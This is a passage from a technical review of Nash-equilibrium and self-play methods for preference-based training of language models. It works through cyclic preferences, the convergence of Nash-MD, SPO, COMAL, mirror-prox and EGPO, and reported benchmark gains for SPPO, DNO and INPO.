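Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the last two cases on a language model, Gemma 2 2B, with colours as the responses. They generated 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population in which three people in five preferred blue to red and red to green, and the other two preferred red to green and green to blue. They then trained one policy on a Bradley–Terry reward model and another with a self-play method designed to find the equilibrium. The reward-trained policy almost always answered red, but switched to blue when the researchers removed green. The self-play policy almost always answered blue, with or without green.

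When the simulated preferences formed a balanced cycle, the self-play policy gave each colour about a third of the time. The reward-trained policy settled on green, although green was no better than the other colours. Both policies reached the outcomes that theory predicts, but the experiment used only three one-word answers and known preferences, so the result may not hold for long responses and a real judge.

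The equilibrium is also only partly protected against irrelevant options. Removing a response that has no share in the equilibrium does not change it, but removing B from the running example leaves C as the Condorcet winner, so A's share falls from one sixth to zero even though the judge's comparison of A with C has not changed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues claim independence of irrelevant alternatives only in a weaker, probabilistic sense.

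### Objections to the equilibrium

One objection to the equilibrium is that it mixes responses of unequal merit. In the running example, a user has a one-in-six chance of getting B, which loses to A 90% of the time. Defenders can reply that merit has no clear meaning here, since B is the only response that beats C. Munos and colleagues also argue that mixing suits a divided population. When the three groups in their example are the same size, the equilibrium gives each of the three responses a third of the time.

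Whether a policy should mix the responses in a cycle depends on where the cycle comes from. If the cycle reflects real disagreement between people, mixing gives each group some of the responses it prefers. If it comes from a judge's errors on a factual question, mixing only ensures that the policy is wrong some of the time.

Worst-case performance may also be the wrong criterion for a deployed model, because no adversary chooses the responses it competes with. Against a rival that picks A, B or C at random, always answering A wins 60% of the time, while the equilibrium wins 50%. The equilibrium is a better choice when the rival can adapt, as when developers repeatedly train new policies to beat the old one.

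The equilibrium also doesn't account for a response's average win rate. In the X, Y, Z example, 40% of people rank X last, while everyone ranks Y first or second. Y wins 70% of its comparisons on average and X only 60%, so there is a reasonable case for Y. The counterargument is that Y's lead disappears when Z is left out.

Win rates also don't measure how much people care, since a 60% win rate could mean that 60% of people have a mild preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* bounds the utilitarian distortion of maximal lotteries, which is the worst-case loss in total satisfaction from using only the comparisons and not the strength of people's preferences. The bound is a good answer to the objection that the equilibrium could do unlimited harm by ignoring how strongly people feel. But it covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show that the equilibrium satisfies a typical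 population better than the Borda winner would.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive than a reward model to small changes in the population. If the group in their example that prefers y2 to y1 shrinks by one percentage point, the equilibrium moves only to 33.8% each for y1 and y2 and 32.3% for y3. But the equilibrium isn't always this stable. In the running example, if P(C≻A) falls from 0.6 to just above 0.5, the equilibrium gives C about 80% of the time and A about 20%. If P(C≻A) falls just below 0.5, A becomes the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium always gives A. A tiny change in the judge can therefore switch the policy from mostly C to always A, while the Borda winner is A in both cases.

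### Does the equilibrium preserve minority views?

Mixing, which Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer X and 49% prefer Y, the equilibrium always gives X, as a reward-maximising policy would.

Shi and colleagues therefore consider a stricter goal, preference matching. Under Bradley–Terry, the target gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), so a 51–49 split between two responses would give a policy that chooses them 51% and 49% of the time. They prove that if the payoff is a smooth function of the preference between two responses, and has the same value whenever a response is compared with itself, no such payoff makes the target the unique equilibrium for every set of preferences.

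A payoff that also depends on n, the number of possible responses, can make the target an equilibrium. Shi and colleagues consider this impractical for language models because n is unknown and enormous.

### The equilibrium with a KL penalty

Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty to the game, for two reasons: the judge may be less accurate on responses unlike those in its training data, and the reference policy may be known to be safe. They subtract each player's penalty from its own score and add it to the other's:

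P_τ(π≻π') = P(π≻π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium for any τ above zero. Its formula follows from the exp(r/τ) rule for ordinary reward training. Against a fixed opponent, a response's reward is its win rate against that opponent. At the equilibrium, the opponent is the policy itself, so

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y≻π*) / τ)

This is a fixed-point equation because the policy appears on both sides, so the policy must be the best answer to itself. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the odds between two responses can change by at most a factor of exp(1/τ), or about 22,000 when τ is 0.1, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward sets no such limit.

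If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, the running example has these solutions:

| Penalty τ | A | B | C | Strongest single response against the policy | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 30% | 34% | A | 58.6% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 13% | 48% | C | 52.6% |
| 0.01 | 19% | 15% | 66% | C | 50.5% |
| None | 17% | 17% | 67% | none | 50% |

With a strong penalty, the policy stays close to the reference, so each response's win rate against the policy is close to its Borda score against the reference. A is then the most likely response, and C overtakes it only when τ falls below about 0.16. The penalty therefore determines both how far the policy moves from the reference and how far the result moves from the Borda ranking toward the equilibrium.

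The impossibility result for preference matching applies to games without the penalty, and adding the penalty can avoid it. If Bradley–Terry holds, the payoff is the log-odds, τ is 1 and the reference policy is uniform, then each response has a probability proportional to exp(r), exactly as preference matching requires. Ordinary reward training with the same penalty gives the same policy. But a real reference policy isn't uniform, so its preferences would remain in the result.

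In exchange, the policy gives up its guaranteed 50% win rate. At the regularised equilibrium, only the penalised score is at least one half against every rival. For the actual win rate, this means

P(π*≻π') ≥ ½ − τ · [KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref)]

A rival that is further from the reference than π* can therefore win more than half the time, as the last column of the table shows. The bound is especially weak for long responses. If the reference policy assigns a long answer a probability of e^−300, a rival that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of 300. Even with τ = 0.01, its penalty is 3, which exceeds the range of possible win rates. Unless π* is almost as far from the reference, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing about π*'s win rate against that rival.

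## Does self-play converge to the Nash equilibrium?

Self-play trains a policy on its win rate against itself. When preferences cycle, the simplest version circles around the Nash equilibrium instead of converging to it, and with a fixed step size the circles grow. The average of all the policies from training can still approach the equilibrium, but developers normally keep only the last one. Several methods make the last policy converge, though the proofs assume that the policy stores a separate probability for each response.

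### The simplest rule on the running example

The simplest rule reweights each response by the exponential of its win rate against the current policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y≻π_t))

Here η is the step size. This rule, known as multiplicative weights, is also a form of mirror descent, because each update maximises the win rate against π_t minus a KL penalty of strength 1/η for moving away from π_t. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) point out in *COMAL* that language-model methods such as SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization approximate this rule.

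The table below applies it to the running example with η = 10. The main language-model runs in *COMAL* used values between 10 and 500, so this setting is not extreme. The KL column measures the distance from the equilibrium (A 1/6, B 1/6, C 2/3) to the policy.

| Updates | A | B | C | KL from the equilibrium | Strongest single response against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.23 | A, wins 60% |
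| 1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.54 | C, 56% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.02% | 80% | 0.94 | C, 52% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 99% | 1.05 | B, 60% |
| 13 | 0.01% | 25% | 75% | 1.16 | B, 58% |
| 17 | 8% | 87% | 5% | 1.59 | A, 84% |
| 19 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 3.34 | C, 60% |

A rises first because it beats B easily. This drives B almost to zero, which leaves A with nothing to beat, so C takes over. Once C is common, B has the highest win rate and grows back. Then A rises again.

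The calculation uses exact win rates, but a trainer has to estimate them from samples. After five updates, B's share is about 0.02%, so a trainer who draws eight responses per prompt would see B in only about one group in 550. Until B turns up, the policy can't learn that B beats C. In practice, a cycling policy may therefore look as if it has settled on C.

### Why the circles grow

Suppose the step size shrinks towards zero, so that the policy changes smoothly. The logarithm of each response's probability then changes at a rate equal to its win rate minus one half. The KL divergence from the equilibrium π* to the policy π is

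KL(π* ‖ π) = Σ π*(y) · ln[π*(y)/π(y)]

and it changes at the rate ½ − P(π*≻π). In the running example every response ties with the equilibrium, so any policy also ties with it, and the rate is always zero. The policy neither approaches the equilibrium nor leaves it. From equal shares, A peaks at 49%, then C at 91%, then B at 49%, and the policy returns exactly to its starting point.

With a fixed step size, the update overshoots. Writing out the rule gives an exact result:

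KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1})

The last term is positive whenever the policy moves, so every update increases the distance. A smaller step slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

The equation holds only when every response ties with the equilibrium. If a prompt has a Condorcet winner and the step is small enough, the pull towards the winner outweighs the overshoot, and simple self-play converges. Cycling is therefore a problem only on prompts without a Condorcet winner.

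### Average against last iterate

Averaging the 19 policies before the last row of the table gives 17% A, 21% B and 62% C, which is close to the equilibrium. The best single response against that mixture is A, which wins 52% of the time.

There is a general reason why averages do well. A response that kept beating the policy would keep gaining probability, and no probability can exceed 1, so its total winning margin over training has a limit. After T updates, the win rate of response y against the average policy exceeds one half by at most

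ln(1/π_1(y)) / (ηT) + η/8

where π_1 is the starting policy. This bound is useless for η = 10. The average above comes out well because the policy has just gone round the circle once, and it need not settle if training continues with such large steps. With the best step size for a given T, the bound becomes √(ln(1/π_1(y)) / 2T). Limiting a rival to 51% then takes about 5,500 updates for three equally likely responses. For a long answer with a starting probability of e^−300, it takes 1.5 million.

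Deploying the average also means storing every past policy and picking one at random for each answer. That is impractical for large language models.

### SPO

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPO, a training method built on the average-policy guarantee. (SPPO is a different method with the same full name, "Self-Play Preference Optimization".) The usual way to solve such a game is to train two policies against each other, but Swamy and colleagues prove that training one is enough. If two players start with the same policy, antisymmetric preferences give them the same feedback, so they make the same updates and remain identical.

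In self-play, the average policy converges to the Nash equilibrium under any no-regret learning rule, which is a rule whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. It converges as fast as the rule's average regret vanishes, typically at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of training rounds. If one policy clearly beats all the others, the rate improves to about 1/T.

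In practice, SPO samples several responses, compares them, and rewards each with its share of wins. For tasks without prompts, Swamy and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by rewarding each new sample with its win rate against a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. This doesn't work for a language model because old responses in the queue would answer different prompts, so the trainer has to compare several responses to the same prompt.

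In the simpler of two tests with cyclic preferences, three populations each had a consistent ranking of three options, but the rankings differed and the combined preferences formed a cycle. Across a range of population sizes, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training on a Bradley–Terry reward model typically ended at a single option far from it.

The other test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. A run lost to any run that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, and within a slice the run that ended further from the centre won. By symmetry, the equilibrium spreads its end points evenly around the centre. Over training, the robot's end points traced full circles with a radius of about 10. This matches the equilibrium on average, as Swamy and colleagues say, but the policy also kept rotating, as the theory predicts for the last iterate.

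The practical version of SPO returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data, a choice the theorem doesn't cover. In the running example, the policy after 19 updates beats the one after 17, which beats the one after 8, which beats the one after 19, so the best checkpoint depends on the opponents in the validation set. Swamy and colleagues did not test SPO on language models.

### Nash-MD and the pull towards a reference

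Nash-MD, the algorithm in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, stops the circling by pulling the policy back towards the reference policy π_ref at every update. It starts by forming a geometric mixture of the two:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

It then applies the simple rule to this mixture, with the mixture itself as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y≻π_mix))

The target is the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty of strength τ, written π*_τ. Munos and colleagues prove that

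KL(π*_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η²

At each update, the pull shrinks the distance by the fraction ητ, and the overshoot adds at most 2η². When η is small, the pull exceeds the overshoot except very close to the target. With a fixed η, the bound levels off at 2η/τ instead of reaching zero. If η falls over time as 2/(τ(t+2)), the last policy's distance after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). Because the constants are large, with τ = 0.1 the bound guarantees a KL divergence of 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates, although real convergence may be much faster.

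The special opponent isn't essential. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that self-play against the current policy also converges to π*_τ, as long as the update includes the pull and η is at most τ/(τ² + ½). The distance then shrinks by a constant factor of at least ητ/2 per update. (One of their tables lists Nash-MD as non-convergent, which conflicts with Munos and colleagues' theorem and with their own description of it elsewhere in the paper.)

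Self-play can also converge without the KL penalty for moving away from the current policy, using only the penalty for moving away from the reference. The next policy is then the best response to the current one under that penalty. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that this method converges at a geometric rate if the part of the preferences that can't be explained by scoring each answer separately is small enough. In the running example with a uniform reference policy, it converges when τ is above about 0.09. Below that, the cycle is too strong for the penalty, and the policy moves away from the equilibrium again.

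Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on text summarisation, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the evaluator. They varied β, the weight of the initial policy in the opponent mixture. The policy plays against itself when β = 0 and only against the initial policy when β = 1.

| Weight of the initial policy (β) | Win rate against pure self-play |
|---|---|
| 0.125 | 59% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.375 | 55% |
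| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 31% |
| 1 | 21% |

Mixing a small amount of the initial policy into the opponent may help, but the results don't change smoothly with β when β is low, which suggests that much of the difference is run-to-run noise. Playing only against the initial policy is clearly worse, because once the policy beats that opponent almost every time, it has little left to learn from it.

They also tested a less computationally demanding substitute for averaging, in which the opponent's network weights are a moving average of past weights. The averaged policy won 48% of comparisons with the last policy in one run and 66% in the other. The theorem about averages doesn't apply here because averaging weights isn't the same as mixing policies.

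### COMAL and a moving reference

The fixed reference makes the last policy converge, but to the penalised equilibrium, which some rivals can beat more than half the time. COMAL (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm) removes this error by solving the penalised game, making the solution the new reference, and repeating. Each round satisfies

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(P(y≻π_{t+1}) / τ)

This is the simple rule with η = 1/τ and one change: the opponent is the new policy instead of the old one. That reverses the sign of the error. When every response ties with the equilibrium,

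KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)

so every round brings the policy closer. Because π_{t+1} appears on both sides of the update, the trainer can't compute it in one step. COMAL finds it with an inner loop of self-play that includes the pull towards π_t. In the running example with τ = 0.1, solving each round exactly gives:

| Round | A | B | C | KL from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
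| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 39% | 13% | 48% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 29% | 8% | 63% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 20% | 8% | 73% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 11% | 13% | 76% | 0.02 |

The policy still circles, but it spirals inwards, and near the equilibrium the KL divergence falls by about 40% per round.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to an exact equilibrium for any fixed τ, even if the inner loop is only approximately solved. They give no rate for this result, but show that a variant with a fixed reference and a very small τ gets within ε of the equilibrium in about 1/ε² updates.

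The synthetic test used three responses, a, b and c, where b beats a and c beats b with probability 0.9 each, and a beats c with probability 0.8. The Nash equilibrium gives a, b and c shares of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. All methods started from shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

- SPPO and iterative IPO, which fits the simple rule's update with a squared loss on pairs of responses, both cycled and moved away from the equilibrium.
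- Iterative DPO cycled between policies that almost always gave the same response. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains the policy directly on Bradley–Terry preferences without a separate reward model. Its cycling resembles the effect of retraining a reward model after each round.
- INPO, which keeps a fixed reference, converged to the penalised equilibrium and stopped there.
- COMAL reached the true equilibrium, using 200 rounds of 25 inner updates.

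This is a fair demonstration of the theory, since all the methods faced the same small cycle. The language-model experiments are much weaker evidence about cycles. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on instructions from UltraFeedback, and their judge averaged the win probabilities from two Bradley–Terry reward models with equal weights. Such a judge can't produce a cycle, because it always prefers the response with the higher total reward. If d₁ and d₂ are the differences in reward between two responses under the two models, the average of σ(d₁) and σ(d₂) exceeds one half exactly when d₁ + d₂ is positive. Their own example of a cycle from two Bradley–Terry models uses unequal weights of 60% and 40%.

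With no cycles, each prompt has a best response (barring ties), and simple self-play should converge to it with small enough steps. COMAL still beat iterative IPO in 60% of comparisons on Llama and 57% on Qwen, and beat INPO in 64% and 58%, so these gains must come from something other than handling cycles. On Llama, the researchers strengthened COMAL's KL penalty after the first six iterations but kept each baseline's setting fixed. That can't explain the Qwen results, where all methods used the same setting. COMAL also won 90% of comparisons against the original Llama model, slightly fewer than iterative IPO's 94%.

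In a smaller experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the judge read both responses together, so its preferences could have been cyclic. COMAL's best checkpoint beat the best checkpoint from iterative IPO 56% of the time and the best checkpoint from the better INPO run 51% of the time.

### Mirror-prox and EGPO

Another way to stop the overshoot is to look one step ahead. Mirror-prox, which Arkadi Nemirovski published in 2004, uses the simple rule to make a trial policy, then goes back and updates the original policy using win rates against the trial:

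π_trial(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y≻π_t))

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y≻π_trial))

The trial policy estimates the opponent's next policy, so mirror-prox approximates a COMAL round without an inner loop. In the running example with η = 10, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 12% per update once the policy is close. With η above about 12, the policy moves away from the equilibrium instead. An optimistic variant halves the sampling by replacing the trial with a forecast of the win rates, calculated as twice the current rates minus the previous ones. In this example, it is stable only up to about η = 7.

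*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Daniil Tiapkin and colleagues, is one of several papers that apply mirror-prox to language-model training. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, by Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), combines the look-ahead with the pull towards a fixed reference. Both EGPO updates start from π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) instead of π_t(y).

With exact win rates, they prove that the KL divergence to the penalised equilibrium shrinks in proportion to (1 − ητ)^T. With a uniform reference policy and a very small τ, the last policy comes within ε of the true equilibrium after roughly 1/ε updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the proof requires η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With three responses, τ = 0.1 and the largest permitted η, cutting the bound by a factor of 100 takes about 325 updates. For a language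 model, n is so large that the permitted step is practically zero. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues' condition for the penalised game, η ≤ τ/(τ² + ½), doesn't depend on n.

Unlike most analyses of these methods, EGPO's also covers noisy win rates. Noise with variance σ² adds an error of up to 4σ²·ln(3n)/τ to the KL bound, and longer training does not reduce it. If the trainer estimates each win rate from m yes-or-no verdicts, σ² is at most 1/(4m). With three responses and τ = 0.1, bringing the error below 0.01 would take about 2,200 verdicts per response per update. This is a worst-case figure, but it shows why a guarantee that assumes exact win rates is a poor guide to training with eight samples.

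In simulations with small tables, EGPO's advantage was largest at τ = 0.01, the weakest penalty tested. With stronger penalties, ordinary self-play with the same penalty did about as well as EGPO, which fits Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues' proof that this form of self-play also converges.

Zhou and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B on safety prompts, with a fine-tuned copy of the same model as the judge. They selected each method's two best checkpoints by win rate against the reference model. EGPO's checkpoints beat the reference model 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD and 70 to 72% for MPO, a method similar to COMAL that also updates its reference policy. Head to head, EGPO beat Nash-MD 53 to 56% of the time and MPO 51 to 53%. All methods ran for the same number of epochs, but each EGPO update uses two training iterations.

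MPO beat Nash-MD directly, and both beat the reference model, so the results don't form a cycle. The paper describes the judge as non-transitive because MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference, but that only makes the margins inconsistent with the ranking.

### From small tables to neural policies

All these proofs treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for each response, so an update can raise one response's probability without changing the relative probabilities of the others. A neural network shares its weights across responses and prompts, so making one answer more likely also changes others. Training finds its update by minimising a loss function, which a few gradient steps only do approximately. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks because the losses may be non-convex. EGPO avoids the inner minimisation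 by taking single gradient steps on a version of the IPO loss. For a table, these steps match the theory exactly, but only if the trainer draws the pairs uniformly from all possible responses. Zhou and colleagues approximated uniform sampling by sampling from the policy at a high temperature.

COMAL's proof also assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial policy could produce. This holds in the running example. But a language model gives some probability to almost any string of tokens, including gibberish, and the equilibrium gives gibberish zero probability if some group of sensible answers always beats it. The assumption also fails on any prompt with a Condorcet winner. The algorithm may still converge in these cases, but the proof doesn't cover them.

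The language-model experiments don't fill this gap, because they compare finished policies with one another. An equilibrium policy must have a win rate of at least 50% against every rival, including one trained to beat it. A direct test would freeze the final policy, train a new one against it with the same judge, and measure how far above 50% the new policy's win rate rises.

### Where each rule ends on the running example

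The table assumes exact win rates, equal starting shares, an equal reference policy, and τ = 0.1 where a rule uses a penalty.

| Rule | What it reaches | A | B | C | Best single rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple self-play, last policy | Circles outwards; shown after 19 updates with η = 10 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 60% |
| Simple self-play or SPO, average policy | True equilibrium, as training lengthens and steps shrink | 17% | 17% | 67% | 50% |
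| Nash-MD with falling steps | Penalised equilibrium | 39% | 13% | 48% | 52.6% |
| EGPO | Penalised equilibrium | 39% | 13% | 48% | 52.6% |
| COMAL | True equilibrium | 17% | 17% | 67% | 50% |
| Mirror-prox with moderate steps | True equilibrium | 17% | 17% | 67% | 50% |

Nash-MD and EGPO can get closer to the true equilibrium with a smaller τ. But Nash-MD's bound grows as 1/τ², so cutting τ from 0.1 to 0.01 requires 100 times as many updates for the same guarantee.

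## Have Nash and self-play objectives produced better language models?

Language models trained with Nash and self-play methods often score several points higher on chat benchmarks than models trained with DPO. But most of the gain also appears when the judge can't produce cycles, so handling cycles is unlikely to be the main cause. Training on fresh samples in each round explains part of the gain, and longer answers inflate some of the reported numbers.

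### Turning the update rule into a loss

The simple self-play rule multiplies each response's probability by exp(η · P(y≻π_t)) and divides by a normaliser Z, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. A trainer can't apply it directly to a language model because Z is a sum over every possible response, and the win rate P(y≻π_t) is an average over every response the policy might give. SPPO, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) and INPO instead each train the network on a loss that approximates the rule.

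Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start by taking logarithms, which gives ln[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] = η · P(y≻π_t) − ln Z. Their method, SPPO, samples K responses per prompt, has the judge compare every pair, and uses each response's average result as its estimated win rate P̂. It then replaces ln Z with the constant η/2 and minimises

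(ln[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η · (P̂(y≻π_t) − ½))²

A response that wins more than half its comparisons gains probability, and one that wins fewer loses it.

The constant is exact only when every response ties with the policy. Otherwise Z is larger, and the target probabilities add up to more than 100%. In the running example with equal shares and η = 10, they add up to 136%. The exact rule gives 67% A, 9% B and 24% C, while the best fit to SPPO's loss gives 61%, 11% and 28%. The approximation therefore moves the policy in the same direction as the exact rule, but by less.

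DNO, by Rosset and colleagues, compares two responses to the same prompt, so Z is the same for both and cancels. In theory, the loss fits the gap between the two log-ratios to the gap between the two win rates. The practical version keeps only pairs in which one response is clearly better and treats that response as certain to win, which turns the loss into DPO with the current policy as the reference. This discards the size of the win-rate gap. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the theoretical target never exceeds σ(1) ≈ 0.73, whereas the practical version sets it to 1.

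Rosset and colleagues also prove that each exact update produces a policy that beats the previous one. When preferences cycle, however, a series of such updates can still lead back to an earlier policy.

Iterative DPO is closer to self-play than its Bradley–Terry origin suggests. If the trainer draws both responses at random from the current policy, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their win rate against that policy. DPO therefore raises and lowers the probabilities of the same responses as the simple rule, but by different amounts. Starting from equal shares in the running example, DPO with τ = 0.1 moves A to 98%, while the simple rule with η = 10 moves it to 67%.

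Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, propose INPO, which adds a pull towards a fixed reference policy and avoids estimating win rates. For two responses, define

h(y, y') = ln[π(y)/π(y')] − ητ · ln[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')] − (1 − ητ) · ln[π_t(y)/π_t(y')]

The exact update makes h equal to η times the difference between the two win rates. INPO instead asks the judge for one verdict on the pair and minimises

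(h(winner, loser) − η/2)²

The fixed target works because a response that wins 70% of its comparisons is pulled up in 70% of its pairs and down in the other 30%, and these pulls average out to its win rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss differs from the exact one only by a constant.

The proof requires random pairs from the current policy, but the experiments didn't use them. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight responses, found the best and worst with a knockout tournament, and trained on that pair. The tournament takes 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, but it selects extreme pairs, so the exact link to win rates is lost.

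### The reported results

The main benchmark in these papers is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo judges the model's answers against GPT-4-Turbo's own answers. The score is the model's win rate. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which correct statistically for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Method | Starting model | Training judge | Rounds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
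| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM, a pairwise model with 0.4 billion parameters | 3 | over 11 points lower | 28.5% |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 3 | over 11 points lower | 38.8% |
| DNO | Orca-2.5 7B | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | 10.8% | 22.6% |
| DNO, ten times the prompts | Orca-2.5 7B | GPT-4-Turbo | 6 | 10.8% | 33.1% |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on instructions | Pairwise model based on Llama-3-8B | 3 | 16.0% | 42.6% |

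The methods can't be ranked from these rows because the starting models and judges differ. The INPO paper reports a more direct comparison, in which SPPO was run with the same starting model and pairwise judge as INPO and reached 32.8%, ten points below INPO.

The DNO abstract reports a gain from 7% to 33%, but the 7% is the raw win rate and the 33% is length-controlled. If both are length-controlled, the gain is 22 points instead of 26. DNO's training data included GPT-4-Turbo's answers as well as the policy's samples, and GPT-4-Turbo judged them. AlpacaEval uses the same model as judge and opponent, so some of the gain may come from imitating a style that this judge rates highly. Wu and colleagues point out that SPPO needed no answers or verdicts from GPT-4.

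### Do the gains come from cycles?

The most useful comparison comes from the INPO experiments, which tested two training losses with each of two judges. One judge was a Bradley–Terry reward model and the other a pairwise model, so only the second could produce cycles. Arena-Hard measures win rates against an older GPT-4 on 500 technical questions, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10 on 80 questions.

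| Loss | Judge | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Bradley–Terry | 28.3% | 24.2% | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairwise | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.29 |
| INPO | Bradley–Terry | 37.6% | 34.7% | 8.27 |
| INPO | Pairwise | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |

With the Bradley–Terry judge, INPO beat iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval. Cycles can't explain that lead, because Bradley–Terry preferences are always transitive. With the pairwise judge the lead grew to 14.1 points, and cycles could explain the extra 4.8. But on Arena-Hard the lead was smaller with the pairwise judge, at 8.2 points, than with the Bradley–Terry judge, at 10.5, so the pairwise judge didn't consistently increase INPO's lead.

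The pairwise judge improved INPO on all three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption, and note that pairwise models also do better on RewardBench. But RewardBench contains no cycles, so a better score there shows only that the judge is more accurate, which would improve training even if preferences never cycled.

INPO's data selection also discards some evidence of cycles. After the tournament, the researchers compared the best response with the worst and dropped the pair if the worst won. In a knockout tournament, a chain of verdicts leads from the best response down to the worst, so a win for the worst completes a cycle, unless ties or position bias caused the reversal.

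In the DNO experiments, GPT-4-Turbo read the responses to a prompt side by side and scored each one on a 6-point scale. Rosset and colleagues built the training pairs from those scores. They call this a "best-effort general preference model", but the labels within a group can't form a cycle because they come from fixed scores.

Wu and colleagues' explanation for SPPO's advantage over DPO and IPO doesn't involve cycles either. Pairwise losses only widen the gap between the winner and the loser, which a network can do by making both less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further. SPPO has a separate target for each response, so it also pushes the winner's probability up.

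Cycles seem to matter little on AlpacaEval. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed closed cycles on fewer than 3% of the benchmark's prompts, so turning all of those prompts from certain losses into certain wins would add less than three points. The judges used in training may cycle more often on samples from a single policy, but INPO's lead over iterative DPO was three to five times this rough upper limit.

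No ablation seems to isolate the effect of cycles, for example by comparing training on a pairwise judge's verdicts with training on the same verdicts forced into a ranking. None of these papers appears to show larger gains where the judge cycles more.

### Fresh samples and repeated rounds

Rosset and colleagues tested several other explanations, all with the same starting model and the same 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback.

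| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8% | 7.0% | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| Offline DPO on existing pairs, four epochs | 19.5% | 18.2% | 1,884 | 7.38 |
| All three rounds of DNO pairs at once | 18.6% | 18.3% | 1,907 | 7.70 |
| DNO, using only pairs that GPT-4-Turbo's answer won | 21.6% | 19.2% | 1,795 | 7.46 |
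| DNO, three rounds | 22.6% | 25.0% | 2,228 | 7.48 |

Ordinary offline DPO delivered about three quarters of DNO's length-controlled gain on AlpacaEval. DNO's three rounds with fresh samples added another 3.1 points. For the third row, Rosset and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all three DNO rounds and retrained the original model on them in one pass. That model finished four points behind DNO, so the order of training matters as well as the data. It did better than DNO on MT-Bench, but the researchers trust AlpacaEval more because MT-Bench has only 80 questions.

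The policy's own wins contributed little after length correction. The version in the fourth row never trained on a pair in which one of the policy's samples won, yet it scored one point below full DNO on the length-controlled measure. It trailed by nearly six points on the raw measure, where full DNO benefited from its longer answers.

With ten times as many prompts and six rounds, DNO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose to 33.1%, but its MT-Bench score was 6.97, barely above the starting model's. So it's unclear whether the extra data and rounds made the model better in general.

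INPO's last policy is guaranteed to converge because of its penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but removing the penalty lowered AlpacaEval scores by only 1.0 to 2.2 points. Three rounds are probably too few to show whether a method converges or cycles, since the simple rule took 19 updates to complete one cycle in the running example.

### Longer answers

Zhang and colleagues (a different group from INPO's) proposed both the General Preference Model (GPM) and General Preference Optimization (GPO). GPO follows SPPO but replaces each win probability with its log-odds and sets ln Z to 0 instead of η/2. They justify the zero on the grounds that responses hardly differ in score near the equilibrium. Early in training, setting ln Z to 0 again makes the targets add up to more than 100%.

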